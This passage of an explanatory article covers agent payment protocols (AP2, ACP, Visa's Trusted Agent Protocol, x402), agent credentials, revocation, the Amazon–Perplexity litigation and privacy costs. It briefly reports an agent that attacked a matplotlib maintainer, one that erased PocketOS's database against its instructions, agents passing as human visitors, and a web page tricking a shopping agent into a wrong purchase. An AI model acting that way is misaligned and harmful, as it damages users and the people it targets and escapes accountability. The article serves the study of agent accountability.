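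When the agent finds some boxes, the seller sends it a signed description of the order. The agent then signs a final pair of mandates containing a hash of that order, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed it. The seller checks the order against the owner's limits. The company that holds the owner's card details checks the payment mandate, sometimes along with the card network, and releases a credential for this purchase. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

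The seller still may not have a signature from the owner. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of AP2, explains that the mandates can be signed with either the owner's credential or a key held by a trusted agent provider. If the provider signs, the proof that the owner agreed is only as reliable as the provider's login and approval records.

Suppose the agent spends $140 on gift boxes that are useless for posting. The mandates and receipts would show what limits the owner approved, what the seller offered and what the agent accepted. If the limits were only "boxes, up to $150", the purchase would have passed every check and the records would support the seller. AP2 doesn't cover how the agent works out what the user wants, or how a bank should settle the dispute. Visa, the card network, considers it unclear whether the user, the agent platform, the developer or the seller should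 answer for such a mistake.

### What the four main protocols prove

The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payment company Stripe, works more like a saved card. According to the protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec*, a buyer stores a payment method in ChatGPT, and OpenAI forwards a single-use token with a spending limit to the seller. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes its version of the token as a limited reference to the stored payment method. The platform and the payment company can therefore connect the purchase to a customer's account. Sellers can also choose which agents to accept ACP transactions from.

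Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol focuses on identifying the agent. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, an approved agent signs its requests to a seller's website, and the seller checks the signature with the agent's public key. VentureBeat reports that a request shows whether the agent is there to browse or buy, and can show whether the customer already has an account with the seller. The signatures build on Web Bot Auth, a general method for identifying automated visitors. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* notes that each signature is tied to a time and can't be reused, so an impostor couldn't get in by copying an old request.

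Coinbase's x402 lets an agent pay a website without a bank account or card. The website replies to the agent's request with a price, and the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. A company called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain, a public ledger, and covers the transaction fee. Anyone can create a wallet for these tokens by generating a secret key, without giving a name.

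| Protocol | What the seller can check | What it proves about the person |
|---|---|---|
| AP2 | Signed limits and a matching signed order | The user, or a provider acting for the user, approved the limits |
| ACP | A single-use payment token | A customer saved a payment method with the platform |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | A signature from a Visa-approved agent | Nothing by itself, though extra data can link the agent to a customer |
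| x402 | A wallet's signature on the payment | Someone, or some program, controls the wallet's key |

A card issuer can check a token's seller, amount and expiry date before any money moves. A stablecoin's program on the blockchain checks only the fields that the wallet signed, regardless of the user's mandate. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the authority gap. In its sample of 26,653 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain network, 98.7% could have been submitted by anyone who obtained the signature. A thief could not have changed the recipient or the amount, so the main effect would have been to let someone else choose when the intended payment was made.

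The weak link between payment and order matters more in a dispute. Ordinary x402 payments include a random number that the seller can't use to identify what the agent bought. In all 300 trials, You et al. passed off a payment as settling a different order at the same price. When they replaced the random number with a code calculated from the order's terms, all 300 attempts failed.

Coinbase already offers a system that does this and also restricts who can submit the payment, but it accounted for only 0.5% of the sample. When a user approves a payment, the wallet shows the address of an intermediate program instead of the seller's, so the user needs other software to confirm who will get the money.

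### Following the money

A wallet address can still lead to a name. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found three wallets that had made about 27 million x402 payments, almost all to themselves. The three wallets received their first funds from wallets belonging to two cryptocurrency exchanges, Binance and Gate. Exchanges commonly check their customers' identities, so investigators could ask them for a name. Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, can also freeze its tokens at an address without knowing who owns it, which helps to stop an agent but doesn't explain its actions.

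Outsiders can use the same public record to measure how much agents really pay. Ling and colleagues counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base between 17 September 2025 and 23 June 2026, worth $44.1 million. They classified 21.2% as fictitious because wallets paid themselves or money circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% stayed within groups of linked wallets, and only 15% reached anyone outside such a group.

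Independent spending was somewhere between about $188,000, which demonstrably reached a listed service, and $20.3 million, which could not be proved fictitious. Because facilitators cover the fees, an operator can inflate the number of payments almost for free. Facilitators' fees for all 136.7 million payments came to only about $356,000.

Visa commissioned a separate analysis from the data company Artemis. After excluding the self-dealing and tests it could identify, Artemis put x402's total at $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions by 21 April 2026. That is about 14 cents per transaction, although Visa describes the average as a fraction of a cent. The total falls within Ling and colleagues' range but is about 80 times its lower end. Neither count shows how many payers were agents, because the ledger doesn't record who or what controls a wallet.

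According to Ling and colleagues, x402 is the only agent payment protocol that outsiders can observe on this scale. No comparable independent count exists for purchases through AP2, ACP or the Trusted Agent Protocol.

### Credentials for agents in general

Many harmful acts involve no payment. The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer needed only a GitHub account and a blog, so a payment mandate would not have identified its operator.

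*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as one running copy that works for one user. Other people and programs could use it to look up the underlying system, its safety certificates and any past incidents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this identifier from identity binding, which links an agent or its actions to a legal person. An identifier alone may be enough to block a misbehaving agent, but a victim who wants compensation needs the link to a legal person. The paper also proposes shared systems for reporting incidents and reversing harmful actions.

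*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes how to connect an agent to a user by extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, existing technologies that let people sign in to one service with an account from another. A login provider issues a token that identifies the user, and another token describes the agent. A delegation token refers to both and states what the user allows the agent to do. A website can check all three before it grants access.

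For the shop's agent, a useful credential would contain:

- an identifier and public key for the agent
- a reference to the owner
- the permitted actions and spending limit
- an expiry time
- the issuer's signature
- a way to check whether anyone has cancelled it

A credential proves different things depending on who issues it. A bank or government can confirm the owner's legal identity, while the agent's provider is better placed to confirm which model and scaffold are running. If the owner issues the whole credential, it proves only that the same key signed each request.

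The issuer or owner can revoke a credential by adding it to a list of cancelled ones, but this works only if websites check the list. Short expiry times reduce the damage when websites don't check. The agents in Bottleneck Labs' August trial averaged about 54 tool calls an hour, so at that pace one could take dozens of actions before a one-hour credential expired. But on long jobs an agent has to keep renewing very short-lived credentials, and an automatic renewal is weak evidence that the owner still wants the work done.

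Sub-agents make it harder to revoke permissions and enforce spending limits. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a 2025 paper from the OpenID Foundation, recommends narrowing permissions each time one agent delegates to another and preserving the chain of delegation back to the person who authorised the work. Cancelling the lead agent's credential should then cancel its sub-agents' credentials too. Narrower permissions alone don't protect a shared budget. If the lead agent passes its $150 limit to two sub-agents, they could spend $300 between them unless every purchase counts towards one running total. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover delegation between agents.

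### Standards and disclosure

Official work on agent identity is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and launched a wider AI Agent Standards Initiative. The paper proposed a project to show how organisations can identify their agents, limit their access, and keep records that link their actions to a person's authority. The project focuses on agents inside organisations, where an employer can require credentials. NIST's guidance is generally voluntary, so an anonymous operator at home would have little reason to follow it.

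Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from January 2026, likewise recommends linking agents' identities to accountable people or departments, but it isn't binding either. The FIDO Alliance, which develops standards for passwordless sign-in, has taken over work on AP2's core specification. Its chief technology officer, Nishant Kaushik, sees only limited support today for delegated authority and for verifiable evidence of what a user intended.

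Companies disclose little about their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined public information about 30 prominent agents. Most did not by default tell websites or other outsiders that they were AI, and at least six used browser settings or internet addresses that made them look like human visitors. Developers of 25 of the 30 published no results from internal safety tests. These figures describe documentation at the end of 2025, so undocumented safeguards may exist, though a website can't rely on an AI label it doesn't know how to check.

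### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have spent a year in court over whether a shopping agent has to identify itself. Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the customer's computer. When a customer asks its assistant to shop, Comet sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Amazon wanted the assistant to identify itself in its user-agent string, a line of text that shows a website what software is visiting. Perplexity chose not to do this. In the letter *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of persistently refusing to operate transparently.

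An honest label would have let Amazon block the assistant, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to omit it. Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep rival agents out, because it sells AI agents itself and uses its shopping pages to show customers personalised recommendations. A rule requiring every agent to identify itself would give large websites more control over which agents their customers can use, unless the rule also limited the websites' right to refuse agents.

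The March 2026 order against Perplexity never took effect because the courts put it on hold during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled it on 4 August. Judge Smith (2026) wrote in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* that, on the facts presented, it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. The court therefore thought Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal hacking law or its Californian equivalent.

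Smith's narrow ruling does not decide whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws for what the assistant does, or whether a company with more control over an agent would count as accessing a website itself. It also leaves Amazon free to set terms of service for its customers. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeals court has not ruled on whether agents must identify themselves.

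Amazon has since turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, an assistant from Meta, and told customers that unauthorised agents violate its conditions of use. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon objects to Muse browsing without identifying itself. On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. If the disputed statement concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, the accusation could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

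In this dispute, Amazon knows whose account an agent is using but can't reliably tell whether the customer or the agent placed an order, because the agent logs in as the customer. If the customer later complains about an unwanted purchase, Amazon would need to know who placed the order to work out whether the customer changed their mind or the agent made a mistake.

### Unregistered agents and borrowed credentials

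Identification is hardest to enforce on people who run agents on their own computers. They can remove identifying code from a free scaffold and use an open-weight model that no developer can switch off. Chan and colleagues suggest that websites and other agents could refuse to deal with agents that have no ID. Sellers have a reason to do so if unidentified agents are used for fraud. An open-source project that accepts contributions from strangers has less to gain from refusing them and would lose some useful contributors.

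Even a valid credential may point to the wrong person. An operator could pay someone else to open an account, much as criminals use other people's bank accounts to move stolen money. The account holder would give investigators a lead but might know nothing about the agent. Thieves can also steal keys. Spending limits and short expiry times reduce what a thief can do with a stolen key, and the payment logs may help show when the theft happened.

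A credential can authorise something its owner never wanted, even if nobody has stolen it. The agent that erased PocketOS's database used a genuine token, and the cloud host had no sign that the agent had broken its instructions. Similarly, a malicious web page could trick the shop's agent into buying the wrong boxes within its $150 limit. The signatures would correctly identify the owner and the agent, but investigators would need the agent's full record to find the instruction that misled it. A confirmation screen just before payment would catch more of these mistakes, but the owner would have to be woken to respond.

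### The cost to privacy

Websites can't require identification only from agents if some agents pass for people. To keep those agents out, a site would have to make human visitors prove they are human. That could expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as whistleblowers or people seeking help with an abusive partner. It would also exclude people without suitable documents.

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to prove that someone is a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer checks the person once, and cryptography prevents websites from linking that person's visits to one another. The credential offers little help to someone harmed by an agent, since it reveals no name and its holder could lend it to an agent. The issuer could instead keep names in a sealed register and release them under a court order. Victims would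 have someone to pursue, but the register would attract hackers, and a government could use it against critics.

Payment records carry similar risks. AP2 requires agents to reveal only the parts of a mandate that each company needs, so the seller of boxes doesn't have to see the owner's other shopping limits. Public blockchains offer less protection. Ling and colleagues grouped separate wallets by tracing who had funded them. Anyone who learned the name behind one wallet could use the same method to find the owner's other payments.

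A narrower rule would require a verified operator only when an agent opens a payment account, sends messages in bulk or gains access to sensitive systems. The companies that provide those services could enforce the rule, and most people could keep browsing anonymously. It would have covered the email campaigns in Bottleneck Labs' trial, though their operator was already known. It would not have covered the matplotlib agent, which needed only a free account and a blog.
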